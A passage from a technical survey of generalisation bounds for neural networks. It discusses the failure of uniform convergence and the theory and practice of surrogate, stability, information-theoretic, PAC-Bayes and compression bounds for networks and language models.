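Rademacher complexity has the same problem. Negating the noise in any subset of the training examples gives a sample as likely as the original. The classifier trained on this new sample misclassifies exactly that subset of the original sample. The algorithm's outputs can therefore produce every pattern of right and wrong answers on the training sample, so the family's Rademacher complexity is close to its maximum. Yet practically every member of the family is wrong on fewer than one new example in 10,000.

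### Two spheres and a wide network

Nagarajan and Kolter also trained an ordinary neural network on a task that, unlike the linear example, has no explicit noise coordinates and no formula for the learned weights. The inputs are points in 1,000 dimensions, spread evenly over two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.1, and the network has to identify which sphere a point is on. The network has one hidden layer of 100,000 ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through. SGD trained it on about 4,000 to 65,000 examples, until it classified 99% of them correctly by a wide margin.

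The test error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. S′ consists of the training points, each moved straight out or in to the other sphere and given that sphere's label. Because the points are spread evenly, S′ has the same distribution as an ordinary sample. The trained networks got all of S′ wrong, even with as many as 60,000 training examples, although the training procedure was not designed to cause this. In two-dimensional slices through pairs of training points, the decision boundary bulges around each training point far enough to include the nearest point of the other sphere. Around random test points, it mostly runs between the spheres.

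The step from S′ to a large ε_alg is the same as before, but here the misclassification of every point in S′ is measured rather than proved. Nagarajan and Kolter prove the failure in full for an infinitely wide network with exponential activations in which only the last layer learns. In that case, the number of noise coordinates has to grow only with the logarithm of n.

They conjecture that deep networks learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale, and so generalise well, but have small fluctuations near the training points. New examples almost never land in these fluctuations, but a uniform bound still has to account for them. This could plausibly explain why bounds are so large, but there is little evidence for it outside constructed tasks. The proof needs a way to turn each training set into another that is equally likely but entirely misclassified, and there is no obvious way to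 do this for natural images.

The effect also depends on the settings. When the outer sphere has radius 2, SGD learns to separate the spheres perfectly, including on S′, and the argument no longer gives a large lower bound. A blog post from Locus Lab, Kolter's research group, adds that the effect may disappear if training stops early, or if the network stays fixed while the number of examples grows large enough.

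For well-separated spheres, Nagarajan and Kolter argue informally that a theorist bounding the generalisation gap of a real network does not know the data distribution. The bound must therefore also hold for other distributions, including one whose two spheres are close enough together to fall inside the bulges. This seems right about existing methods, but it reintroduces a worst case over distributions. The theorem was striking because it showed failure even with full knowledge of the distribution.

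### The failure is in the harmless direction

In all these examples the population error is small and the error on some other sample is large. A guarantee of good performance has to rule out the opposite, a small training error with a large population error. If the gap is defined as population error minus training error, the gap of θ̂(S) on S′ is close to −100 points. Bartlett and Long (2020) make this objection in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, arguing that uniform convergence only has to show that bad models are unlikely to do well on the training data, and that the example contains no bad models.

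A one-sided bound succeeds for the same family. Let 𝒮 contain only samples on which training returns a solution with population error at most ε, where ε is small. Then every member of Θ(𝒮) has population error at most ε. Training error is never negative, so the one-sided gap L(θ) − L̂_S(θ) is at most ε for every member of the family on every sample.

This one-sided bound is circular, because we could choose 𝒮 only by already knowing that the algorithm generalises. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, note that one-sided uniform convergence follows whenever an algorithm's error approaches the best possible, so it can explain that error only if one proves it first. The existing methods that could do so are two-sided in effect. Rademacher complexity, for example, bounds the difference in both directions by the same amount, because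 its random signs are symmetric. Nagarajan and Kolter argue that PAC-Bayes bounds for a single network are two-sided as well. So although the theorem allows one-sided bounds, it rules out the tools that theorists had for proving them.

The larger families that theorists can handle in practice also fail in the harmful direction, where population error exceeds training error. In the ball of weight vectors that Yang and colleagues studied, this gap grows when labels are noisy. Restricting the ball to the algorithm's outputs would remove the weight vectors responsible for the gap, but nobody can describe that smaller family without first working out what the algorithm does.

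### Bounding a neighbour of the trained solution

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied that uniform convergence can still do much of the work if one applies it to a different predictor. Let Q be a surrogate, a predictor that behaves much like θ̂ but depends less on the details of the sample. Then

L(θ̂) − L̂(θ̂) = [L(θ̂) − L(Q)] + [L(Q) − L̂(Q)] + [L̂(Q) − L̂(θ̂)].

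Uniform convergence over the possible surrogates bounds the middle bracket. The outer brackets measure how much the swap changes the population and training errors, and they need separate arguments.

In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, an easy surrogate is the learned classifier with its noise weights set to zero. It has only K weights, so its family is small when K is small. It scores 4 on every input, so its training and population errors are zero. The first bracket is then the 4 errors in 100,000 that the noise weights cause, which we get by working out how the noise behaves on new data. Nagarajan and Kolter mentioned this simplified classifier themselves, but thought a bound for it would not fully explain why the original generalises. Adding a uniform bound for the simplified classifier to the direct argument about the noise gives a useful bound for the original, which no two-sided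 uniform bound applied directly to the original can do in this example.

Negrea and colleagues give an example in which the inputs are strings of 2d bits and the label depends on whether zeros or ones are in the majority. The learned classifier is wrong only on the opposites of its n training inputs (the same strings with every bit flipped), and only when those opposites are not also in the training set. Its population error is at most n/2^(2d), but it gets nearly all of the opposites wrong, so a two-sided bound over the algorithm's outputs is close to 100 percentage points.

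The surrogate discards k bits of every training input. To classify a string, it redraws those bits at random and predicts as the classifier trained on the altered inputs would. Averaged over samples, this leaves the population error unchanged, so the first bracket is zero. The surrogate also no longer encodes the exact opposite strings, so its error on them drops from nearly 100% to about 1 in 2^k. For 100-bit strings and 10,000 examples, the bound on the original classifier's expected gap is about 14 points if the surrogate discards 20 bits and 0.013 points if it discards 30. The bound is still loose, since the true gap is below 10⁻²⁶, but it would be vacuous if the surrogate discarded no bits.

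They also apply the method to linear regression with more weights than examples, where the algorithm returns the interpolating solution with the shortest weight vector. Their surrogate is the solution the same algorithm would return if the labels had no noise. Nobody can compute this surrogate from real data, but the proof only needs it to exist. They use it to show that the trained solution's expected error approaches the noise level under conditions that Peter Bartlett and colleagues found for this kind of regression. A corrected version of the paper withdraws the original claim to have proved this under slightly weaker conditions.

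Uniform convergence contributes more to some of these arguments than to others. In the regression example, the trained solution fits the noise in the training labels and the surrogate doesn't, so their training errors differ by about the whole noise level, however much data there is. That difference has to be calculated separately. Finding a surrogate also requires a good idea of which part of the learned predictor is harmless, which is much of what we want to know about a deep network.

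### Keeping only the settings that fit this sample

Zhou and colleagues proposed a more direct remedy: taking the supremum only over parameter settings with zero training error on the sample actually drawn. In the linear example this removes the troublesome cases, because the classifier trained on S′ gets all of S wrong. The finite-class bound for interpolating solutions relies on the same condition, so letting the family depend on the sample is not necessarily a departure from uniform convergence.

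One test of the idea is a regression problem in which the label depends on a few signal features plus noise of variance σ², and a huge number of weak junk features are irrelevant. The minimum-norm interpolating solution uses the junk features to fit the label noise, yet its squared error on new data still approaches σ², the lowest possible.

A two-sided bound over this algorithm's outputs fails for much the same reason as in the classification example. If we flip the sign of every junk feature in the training sample and train on the result, the solution fits the label noise with the wrong sign on the original sample. It misses each original label by twice the noise, so its squared error on that sample is about 4σ², while its error on new data is about σ². The uniform bound is therefore at least 3σ², but a bound that explained the result would have to approach σ². The theorem covers many interpolating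 methods besides the one with the shortest weights. For the ball of all weight vectors no longer than the trained one, the two-sided gap grows without limit.

Restricting the same ball to interpolating solutions gives an exact result. Among interpolating solutions up to α times as long as the shortest one, the largest population error approaches α²σ². At α = 1 this is σ², the correct limit for the shortest solution, and a solution 10% longer has an error of at most 1.21σ² in the limit. In this problem, a short weight vector and a perfect fit are together enough for a useful bound, but neither is enough alone. The case α > 1 is useful in practice because training outside linear regression seldom finds the shortest solution.

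This also explains why, with noisy labels, the error of the worst interpolating solution in the ball of Yang and colleagues stays above the noise level. The radius of their ball is a fixed multiple of the shortest solution's length. If the radius equalled that length, the trained solution would be the only interpolating solution in the ball, so the extra radius accounts for the whole difference in error between the worst solution and the trained one. The choice of ball matters as much as the restriction to interpolating solutions.

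Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, proved a similar limit for linear regression on Gaussian inputs with almost any pattern of variances. In its simplest form, with high probability every interpolating solution w with length at most B satisfies

L(w) ≤ (1 + γ) · B² · E|x|² / n,

where E|x|² is the average squared length of an input and γ shrinks as n grows. The other half of the argument limits how long the shortest interpolating solution is. If w* is the true weight vector, it has length at most about |w*| + σ√(n/E|x|²). Putting this in for B gives

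L(θ̂) ≤ about ( σ + |w*| · √(E|x|²/n) )²,

which approaches σ² when the second term vanishes. The length needed to absorb the noise grows with n, but the bound divides by n, and the two effects cancel. For this to work, the bound must have exactly the right constant. Zhou and colleagues point out that an earlier general result of the same shape had a factor of 200,000·log³(n) in front, which would be hopeless here.

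A refined version replaces E|x|² by the total variance of the weak directions, leaving out a few strong ones. Suppose the noise has variance 1, one strong direction carries a signal with |w*| = 1, and the weak directions have a total variance of 100 spread over very many of them. With a million examples, the formula gives 1.02, against a best possible error of 1, but the correction factors loosen this bound. The proof establishes only that a constant in γ is at most 66. With that value and δ = 0.05, γ is about 0.18 at a million examples, and at 10,000 it is too large for the theorem to apply. So the result explains why the error tends to the noise level, but it doesn't yet give a good bound for a data set of ordinary size. Koehler and colleagues see no reason why a similar bound should hold only for Gaussian data, but their proof relies on the data being Gaussian.

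### How much a bound has to know

Bartlett and Long found a failure in the harmful direction, though for a narrower class of bounds. Their result covers any bound on the excess error (the error above the best possible) that depends only on the learned predictor, the number of examples and δ, and that holds for a broad range of distributions. The bound may come from uniform convergence or any other method, as long as it doesn't grow too quickly as examples are added. For linear regression with the shortest solution, there are well-behaved distributions for which the true excess error falls at least as fast as 1/√n, while for most sample sizes the bound exceeds a fixed constant with probability at least one half.

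The proof compares two sources of data. In one, inputs come from a continuous distribution and never repeat. In the other, all inputs come from a fixed pool whose size is a constant multiple of n, so inputs from the training sample come up again at test time. The learned predictor reproduces the noisy label of any input that appeared exactly once in training. When that input returns with fresh noise, the expected squared error is twice the noise variance, while the best predictor's error equals the noise variance. A constant share of the pool appears exactly once in training, so the excess error doesn't shrink as n grows.

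One can't tell from the predictor alone which source produced it. Replacing copies of the same input in the training sample with one example that has their average label doesn't change the solution. After this merging, samples from the second source look just like samples from a version of the first. A valid bound must be large for the second source, so it is also large for the first.

Koehler and colleagues explain why Bartlett and Long's impossibility result doesn't contradict their own. The bounds that Bartlett and Long study can't use the training error. In the pool of repeated inputs, the same input appears with different noisy labels, so no predictor can fit them all and the training error is above zero. A bound for interpolating solutions doesn't apply there, so it can be small when inputs never repeat. Koehler and colleagues add that their bound limits the gap, whereas the impossibility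 result concerns the excess error and bounds that don't use the noise level.

### What the theorem covers

Nagarajan and Kolter prove that two-sided uniform convergence fails for particular algorithms on particular distributions, and they show the failure experimentally in one kind of network. They leave open whether uniform convergence would work for gradient descent with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. This is a sizeable exception, since weight decay is common. They regard the unregularised case as the main puzzle because large networks often generalise without regularisation.

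Some later summaries state the result more strongly. The survey by Leroux and colleagues credits Nagarajan and Kolter with proving that, in deep learning, every uniform bound over a set fixed independently of the data is vacuous, because such a set includes models that memorise random noise. Bounds over a network's whole parameter space are vacuous in practice, but the stronger claim doesn't follow from the theorem, and the survey's reason for it is closer to the random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues. In Nagarajan and Kolter's family, every member that matters has a population error of at most ε, and the bound is vacuous because these classifiers have high error on certain samples. The survey also defines the gap as population error minus training error, without an absolute value, and under that definition the largest gap in the pruned family is at most ε.

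Uniform bounds over fixed sets can also be small. Examples are the finite-class bound for a short list of networks fixed in advance and the tight two-sided bound for the fixed set of surrogates used by Negrea and colleagues. Locus Lab sees no conflict between the theorem and the non-vacuous bounds others have computed for networks modified after training, for example by compressing them or adding noise to their weights. The theorem concerns the original network, and such modifications may remove the small fluctuations that cause the failure.

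The theorem uses the same family for every sample, so a family that changes with the sample can avoid the failure. Locus Lab warns that the change has to remove the right members. Several published bounds let the family depend on the data by requiring certain norms to be small on the training sample, but this requirement does not by itself exclude the solution trained on S′. A family that contains only θ̂(S) avoids the problem completely, but it leaves no supremum to take, so the proof has to rely on how the algorithm responds to changes in its data.

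## Can a bound be proved for the trained parameters themselves?

Some bounds avoid the supremum over parameters by measuring how much θ̂ depends on any single training example. If replacing one example hardly changes the trained model, the model hasn't memorised much about that example, and its training error should be a fair guide to its error on new data. These bounds apply to θ̂ itself, but nobody can show that they are small for large networks. The bounds that researchers can compute for large networks mostly apply to an altered version of θ̂, with noise added to its weights or with the weights compressed.

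### Replacing one training example

Write S⁽ⁱ⁾ for a copy of the sample S that has a fresh example in place of its i-th example zᵢ. The example zᵢ helped to train θ̂(S), but it is new to θ̂(S⁽ⁱ⁾). Averaging over all samples therefore gives

expected gap of θ̂ = average over i of E[ loss of θ̂(S⁽ⁱ⁾) on zᵢ − loss of θ̂(S) on zᵢ ].

This formula is exact and holds for every algorithm. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2016) turns it into a bound using uniform stability, which Bousquet and Elisseeff introduced in 2002. An algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if changing any one example in any sample changes the trained model's expected loss on any test example by at most ε, where the expectation is over the algorithm's own randomness, such as the order of the data. Every term on the right-hand side is then at most ε, so the expected gap is too. The supremum is now over pairs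 of samples and over test examples, instead of over parameters.

The expected gap is an average over samples, so the gap on a particular sample could be larger. Liu and Lu (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, cite later proofs that, for losses up to B, the gap is with high probability at most of order ε + B/√n, apart from logarithmic factors. They prove a lower bound of the same order, so uniform stability alone can't guarantee a much smaller gap.

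Hardt and colleagues prove that stochastic gradient descent is stable when the loss on each example is a convex function of the parameters. They also assume that no gradient is longer than K and that gradients change smoothly. Run SGD on two samples that differ in one example, from the same start and with the same random choices of which example to use next. At most steps both runs use the same example, and with convex losses and small enough step sizes such a step never moves the two parameter vectors further apart. With probability 1/n, the step uses the example that differs. A step of size α then moves each vector by at most αK, so the distance between them grows by at most 2αK. The loss changes by at most K times the distance, and adding up the steps gives

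ε ≤ (2K²/n) · (sum of the step sizes).

One pass over the data takes n steps, so with a constant step size α each pass adds 2K²α to the bound, however large the sample is. If K = 1 and α = 0.01, ten passes add 20 percentage points to the bound. More data tightens the bound only if the steps also get smaller. With 60,000 examples and α = 1/√n, ten passes add about 8 points.

Neural networks have non-convex losses, so a step on a shared example can also push the two runs apart. If β limits how fast the gradients change, the distance can grow by a factor of 1 + αβ at each step. With αβ = 0.1, a thousand steps could multiply it by 10⁴¹. Hardt and colleagues control this growth by shrinking the step sizes over time. The two runs are identical until SGD first uses the example that differs. The probability that this happens within the first m steps is at most m/n, so the steps are usually small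 by the time the runs can differ. The number of steps can grow like n^c, for some c slightly above 1, and the bound will still vanish as n grows.

The random-label experiment limits what this approach can prove. Uniform stability bounds the expected gap for every data source, including one with random labels, where the Inception network had a gap of 90 points. The ε of that training procedure is therefore at least about 0.9, even if we only use it on real labels, and a better proof can't lower it. A limit on training time hardly separates real labels from random ones, because fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer. Litman and Guo (2026) make a related objection in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, where they argue that the proofs require a global limit on the gradients (the K above), which is unavailable for non-convex losses.

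Uniform stability can also fail for an algorithm that generalises well. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, the trained classifier gets a training example wrong when its noise is negated. A classifier trained with a different example in place of the original gets the negated version right, so ε is close to 1. The expected gap is still nearly zero, because its exact formula involves only examples that the source is likely to produce, and both classifiers get those right.

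Katende (2026), in *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems*, tries to separate the cases where stability explains generalisation from those where it doesn't. The paper compares two training runs whose data differ in one example. It assumes that, at each step, the distance between their predictors is at most a times the previous distance plus b, where a and b can vary by step. Unrolling this recursion gives a certificate, and a small certificate implies a small expected generalisation gap. For linear regression with the minimum-norm interpolating solution, Katende sketches a proof that the certificate stays above a fixed constant on a non-negligible share of samples, even though the population error is close to the best possible. Put simply, any interpolating solution fits every training label exactly, so changing one noisy label changes the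 prediction at that input by the same amount.

In Katende's experiments, the certificate's growth predicted differences in generalisation between optimisers and between step sizes. Katende acknowledges that this isn't guaranteed in general, because the certificate describes the worst replacement of an example, while test error depends on typical replacements.

### How much the output reveals about the sample

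A bound based on mutual information averages over the samples that the source produces, so a rare bad sample matters less. Let Q_S be the distribution of the algorithm's output on the sample S, over its random seed, and let P̄ be the average of Q_S over samples. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(θ)/P(θ)) over draws of θ from Q. It measures how far Q is from P and is zero only if they are the same. The mutual information I between the sample and the output is the average of KL(Q_S‖P̄) over samples. It is zero if the algorithm ignores the data and large if every sample leads to its own parameters.

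Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, state the bound, which they credit to Russo and Zou and to Xu and Raginsky:

|expected gap of θ̂| ≤ √( 2σ²I / n ).

Here σ limits the spread of the losses, and for losses between 0 and B we can take σ = B/2. If training picks from a list of 1,000 candidates, I is at most ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9, so with 60,000 examples the bound is at most 0.8 points. In the earlier family with one classifier at 2% error and 999 at 10%, training almost always returns the good classifier, whatever the sample, so I and the bound are both practically zero. The finite-class bound for that family was 7.0 points.

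For a neural network with continuous weights, however, I is usually infinite if the seed is fixed, because θ̂ is then an exact function of the sample. With random seeds, nobody knows how large I is. Computing it requires P̄, the distribution of trained networks over all the samples that the source might have produced, and retraining gives little information about P̄. A thousand training runs, each on a fresh sample, will return a thousand different weight vectors whether I is 20 or 20 million. With 60,000 examples, the bound is 1.3 points if I is 20 and vacuous if I is 20 million. Anyone with enough fresh data for those runs could use it to measure the population error directly.

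One way to keep I finite is to add random noise to the weights at every training step, but the algorithm then fits the training data less well. Neu and colleagues add the noise only in the proof. They bound the information in an imaginary noisy run, then add a term for the difference between the noisy final parameters and the real ones. The resulting bound covers plain SGD and depends on how much the gradients vary between batches, how much they change near the path that training takes, and how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the final parameters. With one pass over the data, batches of constant size and steps of order 1/√n, the bound doesn't shrink as n grows, but with batches of order √n it shrinks like 1/√n.

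These rates are weak, and the bound tightens as batches get larger, although networks trained with larger batches often generalise worse in practice. Neu and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't explain why SGD moves towards solutions that generalise well. The bound also applies to the gap averaged over samples, where positive and negative gaps can cancel, so it gives no direct guarantee for a particular trained network.

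### Fixing the reference distribution in advance

P̄ is unknown, but any other fixed distribution P can stand in for it, because the average of KL(Q_S‖P) is never smaller than I. PAC-Bayes bounds, which go back to David McAllester in 1999, use this freedom (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). Before seeing the data, the user chooses a distribution P over parameters, the prior. After training, the user chooses another distribution Q, the posterior, which may depend on the data in any way. For losses between 0 and B, and any λ > 0 fixed in advance, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all Q at once:

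E_Q[L(θ)] ≤ E_Q[L̂(θ)] + ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) / λ + λB² / (8n).

E_Q is the average over draws of θ from Q, and the proof has three steps.

1. For a fixed θ, a lemma behind Hoeffding's inequality gives E_S[exp(λ·gap)] ≤ exp(λ²B²/(8n)). The prior doesn't depend on the sample, so the same limit holds when we also average over θ drawn from P. By Markov's inequality, the average of exp(λ·gap) over P is then at most exp(λ²B²/(8n))/δ, with probability at least 1 − δ.
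2. For any distribution Q, the average of λ·gap over Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(λ·gap) over P.
3. Combining the two and dividing by λ gives the bound.

Q doesn't appear in the first step, so we can choose it after seeing the data. The bound replaces the supremum with a penalty for moving Q away from the prior P. A larger λ reduces this penalty but increases the last term, and at the best λ they sum to B√((KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)). To choose λ after seeing the data, we can apply the union bound to a grid of values, which loosens the bound only slightly. If P puts positive weight on individual settings and Q puts all its weight on one setting θ, the KL term becomes ln(1/P(θ)), as in the weighted union bound.

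For a fixed λ, the Q that minimises the bound is the Gibbs posterior, which multiplies the prior weight of each θ by exp(−λL̂(θ)). *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (Simeone and Romano, 2025) presents it as a generalised form of Bayesian inference. With the zero-one loss, the Gibbs posterior approaches the prior restricted to interpolating solutions as λ grows, and guess and check draws from this limiting distribution. PAC-Bayes thus gives a guarantee for typical solutions that doesn't require a perfect teacher. For the limiting distribution, the KL term is ln(1/p), where p is the prior probability of fitting the training data.

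#### The first non-vacuous bounds for large networks

If the weights are continuous and Q puts all its probability on θ̂, the KL term is infinite. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, therefore spread Q over a region around the trained solution. Their task was to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with 55,000 MNIST training images. The prior was a Gaussian centred on the random starting weights, which don't depend on the data. The posterior was a Gaussian with its own variance for each weight. They first centred it on the SGD solution, then adjusted its centre and variances by gradient descent to minimise the bound.

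Each weight's contribution to the KL term depends on how far the weight has moved from its starting value and how precisely it must be set. A weight that hasn't moved and tolerates as much noise as the prior contains contributes nothing. To keep the KL term small, Q should cover a wide region in which training error stays low, so the method works only if SGD has reached such a region.

The table gives test errors and bounds, in per cent, for some of their networks. The "perturbed" column is the network's average error with fresh weights drawn from Q for each prediction.

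| Hidden layers | Weights | Trained network | Perturbed network | Bound on perturbed network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 600 neurons | 471,000 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 16.1 |
| Two of 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 22.3 |
| Three of 600 | 1,193,000 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 20.1 |
| One of 600, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8 | 50.3 | vacuous |

The KL term for the first network, which has 471,000 weights, was 5,144 nats, or about 7,400 bits. The square-root formula would give a bound of about 24%. Dziugaite and Roy got 16.1% from a sharper form of the theorem, which bounds kl(L̂‖L), the KL divergence between two coin flips whose probabilities of heads are the training and population error rates. This form is much tighter when the training error is close to zero.

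To Dziugaite and Roy's knowledge, these were the first explicit non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with more weights than examples, though the bounds were still five to six times the error of the perturbed networks. On random labels, the same method gave a KL term of 201,131 nats and a vacuous bound, so unlike uniform stability, it distinguishes a network that has learned from one that has memorised. It doesn't explain why SGD ends up in a wide region of low error, which they list as an open question.

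Litman and Guo argue that, at practical scale, the KL term becomes small enough only when the prior is itself tuned along the training path. A common valid way to do this is to train the prior on one part of the data and compute the bound on the rest. At the extreme, Q equals the prior, so the KL term is zero and the bound is a held-out certificate. The more the prior is fitted to the data, the closer the bound comes to such a certificate and the less it explains about generalisation.

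#### From the perturbed network back to θ̂

The 16.1% bound applies to the average over the networks in Q, and the trained network could in principle be worse than average. Several derandomisation methods remove the randomness, and their bounds cover different predictors.

The simplest method draws a single θ from Q and keeps it. In the proof, we can replace KL(Q‖P) by ln(Q(θ)/P(θ)) for the θ drawn, and the bound then holds with probability at least 1 − δ over both the sample and the draw. The bound applies to one network with fixed weights, but that network is a randomly perturbed copy of θ̂ rather than θ̂ itself.

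A majority vote over Q is also deterministic. If the vote is wrong on an input, at least half of Q is wrong there, so the vote's error is at most twice the average error. For the first network in the table, this gives a bound of 32%.

We can bound the error of θ̂ itself by measuring how often it disagrees with the perturbed networks. Its error is at most their average error plus their average rate of disagreement with it, and measuring disagreement requires new images but no labels. With two classes, networks disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, so for the first network the disagreement rate on the 10,000 test images was at most the sum of the two test errors, 1.8% + 3.4% = 5.2%. Adding this rate and 1.2 points for sampling error to the bound on the perturbed networks' average error gives a bound of at most about 22.5% for θ̂.

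The margin method needs no extra data. The margin on an example is the network's output for the right class minus its highest output for any other class. Suppose that noise from Q changes every output by less than γ/4, and so every margin by less than γ/2. If θ̂ misclassifies a new example, the perturbed network has a margin below γ/2 on it. PAC-Bayes bounds the share of new examples with a perturbed margin below γ/2 by the share of such training examples plus a penalty. On each of those training examples, θ̂ has a margin below γ. The error of θ̂ is therefore at most the share of training examples on which its margin is below γ, plus the penalty.

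This method needs noise that is harmless on every input, which forces Q to be narrow and makes the KL term large. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, limit the KL term by starting from a hand-designed network for recognising textures and restricting how far fine-tuning can move the weights. Their penalty is proportional to this distance and shrinks like 1/√n, but the approach needs a good starting point that doesn't depend on the data. Nagarajan and Kolter's objection to two-sided bounds also applies to derandomised bounds of this type.

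### Describing the trained network in few bits

Compression avoids the randomness by using the weighted union bound, with a penalty that depends on the number of bits used to describe the network. The guarantee covers the exact network that the code describes, but that network is usually a compressed copy of θ̂.

*Bound to Disagree* (2026) traces the method from Wenda Zhou and colleagues, who measured a network's complexity by the length of its code after pruning and rounding, to the bounds of Sanae Lotfi and colleagues in 2022. They train the network inside a random subspace, so that a short list of numbers determines all of its weights, and then round those numbers. They use the universal prior, which favours short descriptions. For example, 1,000 numbers of 4 bits each take 4,000 bits, which with 60,000 examples gives a margin of 15 percentage points, whether the full network has a million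 weights or a billion. The subspace itself takes almost no bits to describe, because a random seed determines it. But the bound applies only to a network that does well within the subspace.

#### What the bounds for language models cover

The simplest bounds for language models treat whole documents as examples, because neighbouring tokens (words or pieces of words) aren't independent. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* notes that modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. The document-level bounds of Lotfi and colleagues were non-vacuous, but they required compressing the model more than a hundredfold, which badly damaged its performance.

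Later bounds count tokens instead and limit a different quantity. At each position in the training text, the next token is redrawn from the source given the same preceding text, and the bound limits the model's expected loss on the new token, averaged over all positions. This average measures whether the model has learned the distribution of the next token or just memorised the token that happened to follow, but the bound doesn't apply to the loss on new documents. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* acknowledges that the step from this average to the loss on new documents still needs to be better understood.

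The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual token. It has no upper limit, so the proof mixes the model's predictions with a small share of uniform guessing, which caps the loss. Let C be the length of the model's code in nats divided by the number of training tokens, and let V be the number of different tokens. Leaving out a negligible term, the loss of the rounded and smoothed model exceeds the training loss of the original model by at most

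C·ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + (the increase in training loss due to rounding),

where Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token.

A typical case has 20 training tokens per parameter, about the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute, with 3 bits per parameter and V = 50,000. The allowed gap is then about 1.8 nats per token. The training loss is around 2 nats, so the guarantee is about 3.8 nats, which is far from vacuous because uniform guessing gives about 11. This corresponds to a geometric-mean probability of about 1 in 45 for the right token, compared with 1 in 7 on the training text. The paper reports such bounds at 4 bits per parameter for the Pythia family of open models. The bounds improved as the models grew, but their largest terms depend only on the number of bits per training token, so those terms didn't shrink with scale when that number was fixed.

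#### Coding the training run

The tightest bounds so far for language models with up to billions of parameters come from encoding how to train the model instead of encoding its weights. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) trains a teacher on real data and a student on text the student generates itself. At each step, the student generates numbered candidate batches from a known random seed, and the teacher's probabilities determine which one the student trains on, so that the chosen batch is distributed like the teacher's own output. The code records only the number of the chosen batch. Anyone with the seed, the student's starting weights and these numbers can repeat the student's training and rebuild it without the teacher or the data.

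The expected number of bits for each step is close to the KL divergence of the teacher's distribution from the student's, so the code is short when the two models nearly agree. For models with 100 million parameters trained on 2 billion tokens, the code used one to two orders of magnitude fewer bits per token than encoding the training data itself. At 20 training tokens per parameter, the total was about 1 bit per parameter. In the formula above, with Σ = 0.1 and no rounding error, going from 4 bits to 1 bit per parameter lowers the allowed gap from about 2.1 nats to 0.7.

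The number of bits per parameter also fell as the models grew, so the bound tightened with scale. Qiu and colleagues found that, among models with the same loss, the larger ones had shorter total codes. This is strong evidence that counting parameters, even at a few bits each, overstates how much a large model has learned from its data.

The guarantee covers the student but not the teacher, the model trained on real data, because the teacher has no such code. Qiu and colleagues do not run the encoder, because its search takes time exponential in the KL divergence. They calculate the code length from the divergences instead, which is enough because the bound requires only that the code exists. The code length can only grow during training, so it still includes the bits for things the student learned early and has since forgotten.

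#### Back to the original model

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds a language model's loss by bounding the loss of a simpler surrogate and adding an estimate of the difference between the two losses. The surrogate can use only P features from a pool of m, so the logarithm of the number of surrogates is at most P·ln(em/P). With 1,000 features from a pool of 100,000 and a million examples, this adds about 5% of the largest possible loss to the bound. The estimated difference is the weak point, because Hoeffding's inequality applies to it only when the examples are independent of both models. Those same examples could be used to bound the original model's loss directly, with a smaller margin.

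Adapting a model by its prompt avoids the problem, because the prompt is already a short piece of discrete text and needs no compression. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) studies this case. A prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 216 nats to describe if all prompts are equally likely, which gives a margin of 33 points with 1,000 examples. If a prior that favours plausible text reduces this to 3 nats per token, the margin drops to 18 points. The guarantee covers the prompt in use, with the model's weights held fixed, as long as the examples didn't influence those weights or the prior.

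### Why no bound is tight for every source

The bounds above hold for every data source, but how close they come to the true error varies. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) shows that, in the overparameterised setting, no bound can be close to the true error for all sources and algorithms at once. The paper defines this setting as one where the sample is too small for any algorithm to learn every source under consideration.

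Gastpar and colleagues first consider bounds that depend only on the trained predictor, the training sample and the family. Suppose there are 1,000 possible inputs, the family can label them in every possible way, and a coin flip has decided the true label of each. The learner sees 500 examples. One algorithm happens to return the true labelling, so its population error is zero. Another returns a random labelling that fits the sample, and its error is at least about 25% because at least half of the inputs are unseen. In both cases, the returned labelling is equally likely to be any of those that fit the sample, so the sample and the predictor aren't enough to tell the cases apart. A valid bound must therefore be at least about 25% in both, and even the best estimate, halfway between the two errors, is off by at least about 12.5 points in each case. Gastpar and colleagues prove that such bounds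 fail in this way for any family whose VC dimension is at least twice the number of examples, and that the failure affects about half of the combinations of algorithm and data source.

Knowing the algorithm would settle this case, but Gastpar and colleagues show that an algorithm that learns well on part of a rich family can't have a bound that is tight for every source. In their main example, an input is a list of d digits from 0 to 10, and its label is a weighted sum of the digits modulo 11, with unknown weights. Two different functions of this kind agree on only 1/11 of the inputs. With fewer examples than unknown weights, many functions fit the data, and the algorithm is biased towards those in a particular subspace whose dimension equals the number of examples.

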